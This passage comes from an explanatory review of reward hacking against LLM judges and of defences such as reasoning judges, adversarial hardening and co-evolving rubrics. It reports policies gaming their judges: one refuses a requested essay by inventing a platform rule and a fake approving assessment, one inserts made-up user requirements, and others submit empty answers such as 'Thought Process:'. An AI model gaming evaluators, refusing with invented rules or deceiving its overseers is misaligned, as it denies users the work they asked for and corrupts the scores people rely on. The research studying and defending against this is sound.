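| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, full reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, lower on average than with full reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
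| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell more severely than with medium-length reasoning |

Access to the reasoning of the stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, made the biggest difference. Two 4-billion-parameter judges reasoned before scoring, one trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and the other trained only on its scores. Their agreement with gpt-oss-120b differed by less than one point, but policies exploited the judge trained only on scores in much the same way as they exploited the non-reasoning judges. Targeted training also mattered, because an unmodified Qwen3-4B used as a reasoning judge produced only small gains.

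Rubrics did not make up for a judge's lack of reasoning. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge during both judge and policy training. Before any fine-tuning, the rubrics raised the judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, the judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still exploited it. This is probably because a rubric written from the prompt alone can't cover all the tricks an answer might contain, whereas a reasoning judge examines the particular answer it is scoring.

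Longer reasoning helped. The short, medium and full versions averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens per judgement. The short version also had the fewest training examples, about 125,000 compared with 164,000 for the full version, so length may not fully explain its weaker results.

When the judge compared pairs of answers and each answer's reward was its share of wins within the group, the policy trained with the reasoning judge again did well according to gpt-oss-120b, while the scores of the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge collapsed. The reasoning judge picked the same winner as gpt-oss-120b in 94.8% of pairs, and the non-reasoning judge did so in 90.0%. Comparing pairs took about six times as long as scoring answers one at a time, so Liu and colleagues tried it with only one policy, Llama-3.1-8B.

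### When the policy deceives the reference evaluator

Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found that all of them used the same strategy. For example, when a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused to write it. It claimed that a platform rule prohibited the request, made up the text of a rule that fitted the request exactly, and added a passage that looked like someone else's assessment and praised the refusal as correct.

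For the essay, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real in its reasoning, concluded that the answer contained nothing manipulative, and scored the answer 9 out of 9. The judge prompt already marked where the answer began and ended, and it included an instruction to give a very low score to any answer written to manipulate the judge. Liu and colleagues reworded the prompt several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

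The answers also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark in which another model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's. The table shows win rates statistically adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
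| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

The policy trained with the pairwise judge learned to add extra requirements to its answers, worded as if they came from the user. Its own answer met these requirements, while the other answer might not. GPT-4.1 tended to accept them as genuine. For the hard prompts, the benchmark tells the evaluator to write its own answer before comparing the other two, but this didn't prevent the deception.

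### Whether these judges are more robust

The reasoning judges were far more robust than the others in the sense that their scores stayed closer to the reference evaluator's. But their scores did not stay tied to real quality, since someone who asked for an essay got a refusal and a made-up rule. A developer who watched only the training judge's and reference evaluator's scores would have seen them rise together and concluded that training was going well.

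The reference evaluator can reveal only the errors it doesn't share with the judge. If the hotel owner trains the inspector to check exactly what the owner checks, the two will agree on almost every room, but any dirt the cleaners learn to hide from the inspector will probably escape the owner too. Similarly, imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have corrected the small judges' own mistakes but left them with the larger model's blind spots. This would explain why policies fooled both evaluators only when the judge had learned from that reasoning.

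Another possibility is that reasoning judges are harder to fool, so the only tricks that survive hundreds of training steps are ones that work on many models. The Arena-Hard results support this to some extent, because GPT-4.1, the evaluator there, played no part in training the judge. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses. The Qwen policies also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b without doing as well as the Llama policy on Arena-Hard, which suggests that some of what they learned worked mainly on gpt-oss-120b. Both explanations may be partly right, and an evaluator from an unrelated model family would help to separate them.

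Reasoning removed the exploits that fooled only the small judge, and the policies took much longer to find one that worked more widely. The slower gains of the first several hundred steps may have been real, since the published example comes from step 1,100. The experiment shows that a policy with 8 billion parameters can learn to deceive a much larger evaluator that it never trained against directly. It doesn't show that every evaluator would fall for these tricks. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and much stronger models are now available.

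### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts results in training

Agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured before training, poorly predicted which judges would work. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it collapsed. Policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge with full reasoning, whose agreement was nearly four points lower, reached high reference scores, although those scores were later found not to reflect real quality.

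Other studies have found similar mismatches using different measures of quality. Gupta and Joshi describe a checklist-based judge that was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies. They also cite an answer checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A higher average accuracy can hide an important error, as with the fine-tuned checker that accepted a lone bracket.

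Very low accuracy is still a warning. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those judges had reference answers, so the thresholds may not apply to open-ended writing. The pairwise reasoning judge was 94.8% accurate, which is above the upper threshold, but the policy trained with it learned to insert false requirements.

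How well a benchmark predicts results also depends on how developers use the judge. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict performance in best-of-*N* sampling, where a model writes *N* answers and the judge picks one. Best-of-*N* doesn't change the policy, so a trick that fools the judge doesn't become more common. If one answer in 10,000 contains the trick, only about 0.16% of groups of 16 answers will include it. A training run that samples a million answers would produce the trick about 100 times even if its frequency never rose, and each time the judge rewards it, the policy can become more likely to use it again.

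*RewardBench 2* found that a reward model's usefulness in reinforcement learning also depends on whether it descends from the same base model as the policy, which a single accuracy figure can't show. It cites earlier work showing that the spread of the reward model's scores matters too. A benchmark can test whether a judge separates a good answer from a clearly worse one by another model, but GRPO needs the judge to separate several answers by the same policy. If the judge gives them all a 7, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Liu and colleagues reduced such ties by using probability-weighted scores, as Lee and colleagues had done.

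*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models' accuracy with how much they improved a policy. Models that were more accurate on *RewardBench 2* tended to improve the policy less. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set was a better predictor of improvement. The paper measured improvement mainly by another reward model's score, but the pattern also held when a GPT model compared the policies' answers before and after training.

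Better benchmarks may narrow the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly than those of other benchmarks with results from both best-of-*N* and PPO. But even a test drawn from the right task measures the judge before the policy has adapted to that judge. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that four judges with similar accuracy before training differed in how well they resisted evasion during training, and that reasoning improved one judge and made another worse.

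## Training judges on answers that fool them

Once developers know which answers fool a judge, they can label those answers correctly and train the judge on them. This further training, known as hardening, takes few resources and usually fixes the weaknesses it targets. Its effect on undiscovered weaknesses is harder to establish.

### A policy that stopped answering

Much of this work follows from a failed training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on about 30,000 questions with reference answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the reference and replied yes or no. Partway through the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When Zhao and colleagues gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, it answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:", and nearly all the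 rest with similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

They then tested a range of judges with ten empty answers: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openings, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They drew the questions from five sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to general reasoning, and gave every judge the correct reference answer.

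| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one answer on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. In training, the highest rate matters more than the average because a policy needs only one answer that fools the judge.

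Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's, which made it useless as a judge. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters agreed well with GPT-4o and had low error rates, but the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Asking the judge to reason and taking a majority vote of five verdicts didn't reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues tested the two together, so their separate effects are unknown. The combination lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. These judges were only prompted to reason, unlike the judges in the Meta and Yale experiments that were trained to reason and resisted exploitation for longer.

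Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. In support of this, removing the question from the judge prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic. The error fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning, where a judge often can't tell whether two answers are equivalent without seeing the question.

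### Retraining on truncated answers

To fix this problem, Zhao and colleagues started with a public set of 160,000 examples, each containing a question, a reference answer, a policy's answer and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically just stated what the solution would work out, and labelled it as a wrong answer. None of the ten test answers appeared among the new examples.

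They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples and called the results Master-RM. Training minimised the usual loss for predicting a label:

$$L = -\sum_{(q,\,a^*,\,o,\,v)} \log P_\theta(v \mid q, a^*, o)$$

Here *q* is the question, *a*\* the reference, *o* the policy's answer and *v* the correct verdict. If the judge gives a truncated answer a 0.9 probability of being right, the correct verdict has a probability of 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. The loss falls to 0.01 once the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.99.

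The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted the ten test answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, compared with 0.8% and 5.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement, mainly in the worst cases. An earlier judge, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, already had an average error of 1.1%, down from the original model's 12.6%. But its worst-case error was still 11.5%, which a policy could have exploited.

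A judge that rejected every answer would also resist these tricks, so Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM on ordinary answers too. On 500 answers that five of them labelled by hand, the smaller Master-RM's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.91 for the judge trained without truncated answers. On a difficult benchmark for answer checkers, Master-RM was right 84.4% of the time and the earlier judge 82.5%. Training on truncated answers therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all.

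Zhao and colleagues did not report training a policy against Master-RM, so their results show only that it rejects a fixed list of answers. They also trained it only on empty openings. A policy might instead learn to end a wrong solution by claiming to have checked it, and they leave such patterns to future work.

### Broad and narrow training sets

A list of ten strings is a weak test, because a program can search for short strings that fool a judge and that a policy might plausibly write. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) ran such a search on six general-purpose judges and four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that fooled the judge. This is a worst case, since there were often hundreds of strings to choose from. A typical string fooled the judge on about 30% of questions. The strings also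 worked much less well when added to a written-out wrong solution than when they replaced it.

Master-RM held up fairly well. At least one of the new strings fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the set, whereas the original ten almost never did. None of them fooled it when added to a wrong solution.

Li and colleagues then used the strings to train other judges to resist them. Each judge trained on 10,000 examples, half of them acceptable answers. The other half were realistic wrong answers and fooling strings, which appeared either alone or inside plausible solutions. The team tested two ways of choosing the strings on Omni-Judge, a mathematics judge built on Llama-3-8B. They sorted the 265 training strings by form into nine classes, and 230 fell into two of them. Naive sampling drew strings at random, so most came from those two classes, while broad sampling drew equally from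 all nine.

| Training for Omni-Judge | Fooled by strings from the training collection | Fooled by strings found on other model families | Good answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% | 98.5% |
| Naive sampling | 0.0% | 32.3% | 100% |
| Broad sampling | 0.2% | 10.0% | 100% |

Naive sampling fixed all the problems it covered but no others. On one set of questions, 99% of the remaining errors came from a single type of string that was absent from the training set. Anyone who tested the judge only on strings like those in its training set would have missed these errors and concluded that the judge was fixed.

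Training on the most powerful strings also worked badly. When Li and colleagues trained Omni-Judge on the ten strings that had fooled it most often, strings from other families fooled it on 98.2% of questions, about three times the original rate. Training on ten strings spread across the classes reduced the rate to 4.0%. When they tried to spread fifty strings across the classes, the small classes ran out and two large ones supplied 41 of the strings, which raised the rate to 99.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the results suggest that training on a narrow set of strings can make a judge easier to fool.

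Broader sampling made no difference for Qwen3-30B, whose training collection was more balanced. Both kinds of sampling cut its error from 98.3% to below 1% on strings from other families.

Developers could also strip suspicious symbols and markers from answers before the judge reads them. Excluding such strings lowered Omni-Judge's error from 30.4% to 1.4% without retraining, but Qwen3-30B's error stayed at 94.5% because ordinary words fooled it too.

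### Hardened judges in reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues also tested hardening during reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They gave the policy no fooling strings, so it had to find any exploit itself. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of them.

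With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on competition problems and 3 of 10 on grade-school problems, but no runs collapsed with the hardened judge. On the competition problems, the average number of wrongly accepted answers per run fell from 655 to 42, and the policy's accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.0%.

The policy's main exploit was to submit empty answers, which made up 88% of the answers that the original judge wrongly accepted across both sets of problems. The hardened judge accepted 74 empty answers across the same number of runs, compared with 11,594 for the original. According to Li and colleagues, the training strings didn't cover this exploit, so some of the benefit extended beyond the examples.

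The experiment has several limits. The hardened judge was trained on naively sampled strings, so the result doesn't show that breadth helps in reinforcement learning. A test of breadth with Omni-Judge was inconclusive because the policy never found the judge's weak spot, even without hardening. The policy was also very weak. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the original judge wrongly accepted between 96 and 191 answers, so none of those runs would have counted as collapsed. Even with the hardened judge, 2 of the 10 runs on competition problems ended with answers averaging fewer than 30 words.

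Testing a judge with strings can't replace training a policy against it. General-Verifier, another judge, is a model specialised for checking answers. It resisted almost all the strings in Li and colleagues' tests, with error rates below 4%, yet all five policies trained against it collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge invented one and accepted it. The low error rate may also have depended on the test set-up, since Zhao and colleagues found that a blank space alone fooled what appears to be the same model on 66.8% of competition problems.

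### Making superficial cues less useful

Collecting strings that fool a judge doesn't help much with cues such as length, bold type or a confident opening, which good answers also contain. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) addresses these cues without first identifying them. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of a judge's training comparisons, the judge can be right on 80% of them by counting words, without reading the question.

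Their method borrows answers from other questions. The question "Why does bread go stale?" comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. The software adds four answers to unrelated questions, perhaps including a long, neatly formatted one about sprained ankles. It then labels every possible pair:

- If both answers belong to the bread question, the original label stands (1 pair).
- If only one belongs to it, that answer wins, even if it was originally the rejected one (8 pairs).
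- If neither belongs to it, the pair is a tie (6 pairs).

In the eight mixed pairs, the longer answer wins only about half the time, because the borrowed answers are as likely to be long as the bread answers. Picking the longer answer is now right in about 53% of the pairs with a winner ((0.8 + 8 × 0.5) / 9). The judge does much better by checking whether an answer addresses the question. The same reasoning applies to formatting, stock phrases and any other cue that doesn't depend on the question.

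Liu and colleagues applied this to a judge built on Gemma-2-9B that reads two answers and outputs "A" or "B". Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. They then used DPO to train one policy on the original judge's preferences and another on the new judge's. They tested both on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare a policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline and adjusts the win rate for length. The policy trained with the new judge had a win rate of 52.49%, compared with 33.46% for the other.

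Length is now a weaker cue, but longer answers still win 80% of the original comparisons. Irrelevant answers are also easy for the judge to reject, and a policy under training will usually write relevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses more targeted augmentation, generating answers according to an explicit model of which attributes determine quality and which only correlate with it.

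### Training an adversary to find flaws

Another approach uses reinforcement learning to find the judge's flaws before the real policy does. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduce one version, Adv-RM, for scalar reward models.

High-scoring answers aren't necessarily flawed, so the adversary needs some way to tell an exploit from a good answer. Adv-RM uses a second reward model for this. If *R*₁ is the score from the model under attack and *R*₂ the score from the second model, the adversary's reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* is

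$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold *T*(*x*) is the average score that *R*₁ gives to ordinary answers to the prompt. The constant *C* ensures that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, so the adversary gains most from answers to which the second model gives very low scores.

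For example, let λ be 10, and suppose both models' scores average 0 for ordinary answers. A good answer that scores 1 from each model gives the adversary a reward of 1 − 10 = −9. An answer with gibberish in the middle that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the second model gives it a reward of 1 + 20 = 21. Training therefore steers the adversary towards answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores poorly.

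The adversary found a different flaw in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed that the models had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. Attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others.

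Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by pairing each successful attack with an ordinary answer that scores above average. They label the ordinary answer as preferred, so they need no new human labels. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, then train a new adversary against that model and repeat the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

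Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark would not have shown the difference. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues also tested RRM, which did well, but training with it was less stable. They note that developers could use the two methods together.

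Using more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues think this is because the adversary's answers were too similar, which fits the results with narrow sets of strings. Adv-RM also misses any flaw that both reward models share. For instance, the adversary would get no reward for an invented platform rule that fooled both models.

### Repairing more than the judge

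By the time developers find a flaw in the judge, the policy may have learned to exploit it or may have the same flaw. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repairs both the judge and the policy, using harmful requests as the test case. A third model writes each request by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. For example, a forensics expert might ask for a realistic deepfake for a courtroom demonstration. The model also writes a harmful reply and a safe one. Over time, it favours combinations that have worked before.

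The results determine which model trains on the example. If the reward model gives the prepared harmful reply a high score but the policy behaves safely, only the reward model trains on it. If the policy writes something harmful and the reward model scores it low, only the policy does. If both fail, both train on it. Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first, because a policy trained against a faulty reward model would continue to learn from its scoring errors.

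The policy had 1.7 billion parameters, and the scalar reward model had 4 billion. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose from 75% to 95%. Repairing only the policy, with 3,000 examples and the original reward model, raised it to 86%. Repairing both with 2,000 examples raised it to 91%, which suggests that repairing the reward model accounted for part of the gain.

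The repaired policy also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 7%. Without training examples of harmless requests that look suspicious, it would have refused 19%. Hardening can therefore reduce wrongful acceptances but increase wrongful refusals unless the training data includes both harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar.

A second search succeeded on 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5% in the first. The same kind of search produced the training examples, so the drop mainly shows that the repair worked on the kinds of attack it targeted. Liang and colleagues say their set of topics and tactics may miss rare cases and long conversations, and that they didn't design ARES to resist some specialised attacks.

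Other methods apply the same cycle of attack and repair to different parts of the system. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before reinforcement learning begins. It writes answers that satisfy the rubric but fail the task, revises the criteria to catch the defect, and checks that the bad answer now scores lower. This addresses incomplete rubrics, which retraining the judge can't fix. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains one model to exploit it. A second model learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal representations, then controls how much reward the policy receives.

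### Whether hardening generalises

The most systematic test of whether hardening extends to new attacks comes from Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained scalar reward models with 3 billion parameters against one type of attack at a time, then tested each model against several types. For most attacks, training added a penalty whenever an altered answer *ỹ* scored higher than the original *y*. In its simplest form, the penalty is

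$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde{y}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

where *w* sets its strength. If inserting an irrelevant sentence raises an answer's score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25*w*. If the score falls, there is no penalty.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded. In the first three columns, a program could make up to 512 successive edits to a rejected answer, and the attack succeeded if the edited answer outscored the preferred one. In the last column, the attack succeeded if an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good answer.

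| Reward model trained against | Typos and shuffled words | Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and shuffled words | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Guided token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| A combination of methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

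Each kind of training also gave some protection against the other attacks, though less than against its own. Training on guided token swaps transferred best, cutting the success rate of typos and shuffled words from 93.3% to 73.7%. None of the models trained on plausible word swaps, and that attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time against all of them. The combined training made that attack harder, raising the average number of edits from 49 to 83. A budget of 512 edits is generous, so the success rates exaggerate the danger, but a policy in training also gets a very large number of attempts. Protection transferred even less well between edits and insertions in the search models that Tamber and colleagues also tested.

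The gains in reinforcement learning were modest. A language model compared answers from two 8-billion-parameter policies, one trained with the combined reward model and the other with an ordinary one. It preferred the first policy's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the second's in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original policy, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%, a slightly wider gap.

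These results suggest that hardening generalises to answers similar to the training examples, but only partly to less similar ones. On general reasoning questions, adding truncated English sentences to the training data cut the error for a blank space from 11.5% to 0.1% and for a lone colon from 11.0% to 2.9%. Those answers look nothing like the training sentences but are equally empty. Rejecting an invented platform rule would be a much bigger step, because the judge would have to recognise a false claim in a fluent answer. None of these experiments tested a hardened judge on that kind of deception.

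Even a partial repair can be valuable if it covers the errors that a policy is most likely to reproduce. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication with a faulty checker. True accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points between two repairs that removed the same number of the checker's errors. The more useful repairs targeted wrong answers that the model tended to give to many different questions. Such an answer spreads because each time the checker accepts it on one question, the model becomes more likely to give it on others, while an answer accepted on only a few questions tends to die out. The number of errors a repair removes is therefore a poor measure of its value, much as a judge's overall error rate is a poor predictor of which flaw a policy will exploit first.

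Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most defences against only one kind of error. They also describe a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A judge hardened before the policy's training begins faces a similar change as the policy improves, so some developers keep retraining the judge alongside it.

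## Updating the judge as the policy changes

A judge trained to resist reward hacking before the policy's training begins stays fixed while the policy changes. After enough training steps, the judge is scoring answers unlike those it learned from. Their errors are subtler, and the answers differ less from one another. Developers can reweight the judge's old training data to suit the new policy, or retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers. Retraining keeps the judge current, but it also gives the policy some influence over the judge, because the policy's answers become the judge's training data.

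### How a frozen judge ages

Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without reference answers. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the gap doesn't come from the stronger model failing on harder problems.

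Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes. A stronger model might overlook one case at the start and then reason consistently from there, so every later line looks correct.

This would greatly weaken training. Even if the judge accepted every right answer, *J* would be only 0.68 for the weaker model and 0.17 for the stronger one. If the errors were random, the learning signal would be a quarter as strong for the stronger model as for the weaker one. Switching to a more capable judge might not help much on difficult tasks. On mathematics problems that models solved in only 10–30% of attempts, judges' balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, even for the most capable.

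Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training. A policy might change less during training than those models differ from each other, but it also adapts to its judge's weaknesses.

Fine-tuned judges also lose accuracy, though less. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted nine models into a weaker, mostly older group that solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style problems at the first attempt and a stronger group that solved 42–50%. They trained judges on pairs of solutions from the weaker group, with one right and one wrong solution by the same model in each pair. All nine combinations of base model and training recipe produced judges that were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger group's solutions. The losses may be smaller than in the previous study because these judges only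 had to pick the right solution from a pair that always contained one.

Judges trained from scratch on the stronger group's solutions were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on that group than the outdated judges. Continuing to train the old judge on the new solutions was often enough. This came within a point of training from scratch for two of the three base models, but fell 3.3 points short for the third. The judges also lost up to 10.2 points on questions they hadn't trained on, which suggests that an updated judge should train on answers to the same questions the policy is training on.

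A judge can also become useless for training without making any mistakes. For example, a fixed rubric might require an answer about stale bread to be clear, relevant and polite. Early in training, some answers fail, but once all four answers in a group pass, their scores tie and the policy learns nothing from them, even if only one explains the chemistry correctly.

### Reweighting old comparisons

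In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) update a scalar reward model without collecting new answers or labels. They point out that a reward model trained on the original policy's answers can be wrong for a later policy even with unlimited data. If the model is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere, it becomes most accurate on the answers it sees most often in training, which come from the original policy.

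Their method gives more weight to old comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. If π₀ is the original policy and π_t the current one, the weight for a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l is

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts 1.5 times as much as before.

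These weights vary widely because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 100-token answer becomes 10% more likely, the answer becomes about 13,800 times as likely. To stop a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 13,800 into about 1.01.

One study trained a one-billion-parameter policy to write summaries and retrained the reward model twice during training. The policy's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. After each retraining, the study also reset the drift penalty to measure drift from the latest policy instead of the original. Much of the gain probably came from this reset rather than from the reweighting. In a separate test, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Resetting the penalty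 while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement, although each figure comes from one run.

A larger reward model both labelled the training comparisons and decided which summaries won, so no independent evaluator confirmed the result. A second test with GPT-4.1 nano also used the same model in both roles.

Reweighting the old comparisons can't add information they lack. If none of them contains an invented platform rule, reweighting them won't teach the reward model to reject one. The reward model needs to be trained on comparisons that include the current policy's outputs.

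### DynamicRubric

In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent alternate between training a policy and training part of its judge. The judge consists of a generator that writes criteria and a checker that applies them. The policy and the generator start as separate copies of Qwen3-8B, and the checker stays frozen.

Each round begins by updating the generator while the policy stays fixed:

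1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The generator reads the prompt and all eight answers. It then writes a list of yes-or-no criteria meant to separate them, each with a weight from 1 to 5.
3. The checker applies every criterion to every answer. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
4. GRPO compares several lists of criteria for the same answers and reinforces the generator's better lists.

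The generator then stays fixed while the policy trains. The policy writes new answers, the generator and checker score them in the same way, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards.

The generator earns part of its reward for separating the answers. For criterion *m*, let *w*_m be its weight and v̄_m the share of answers that meet it. The separation reward is

$$R_{\text{sep}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, \bar v_m (1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

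The product v̄(1 − v̄) is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers meet the criterion, and zero when all or none do. Suppose the policy writes four answers about stale bread:

| Criterion | Weight | Answers that meet it | v̄ | v̄(1 − v̄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what happens to the starch | 5 | A, B | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Addresses the question | 1 | A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0 |
| Uses a bulleted list | 2 | C | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

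The separation reward is (5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.1875) / 8, or about 0.20. Answers A and B score 0.75, C scores 0.375 and D scores 0.125.

If every verdict is reversed, as if the criteria had been "doesn't explain what happens to the starch" and so on, the shares become 0.50, 0 and 0.75. The separation reward is still 0.20, because swapping v̄ with 1 − v̄ leaves their product unchanged. But A and B now score 0.25, C scores 0.625 and D, previously the worst answer, scores 0.875. The separation reward therefore encourages the generator to find differences but can't show which side of a difference is better.

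Ranked examples, called anchors, supply the direction. Each prompt comes with a ranked list of seven answers. The generator writes its criteria from the policy's answers without seeing the anchors, and the checker then applies those criteria to the anchors. If *S*_i is the score of the anchor ranked *i*, the generator also earns

$$R_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i<j} \frac{\log \sigma(S_i - S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}$$

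The denominator gives most weight to pairs near the top of the ranking and to neighbouring answers. With only three anchors, scores of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in the right order give a reward of about −1.10. Reversing every verdict reverses the scores and lowers the reward to about −1.73, so the reward isn't symmetrical.

The anchors come from Nectar, a public dataset from 2023, and GPT-4 ranked them, so the direction is based on an older model's preferences rather than people's.

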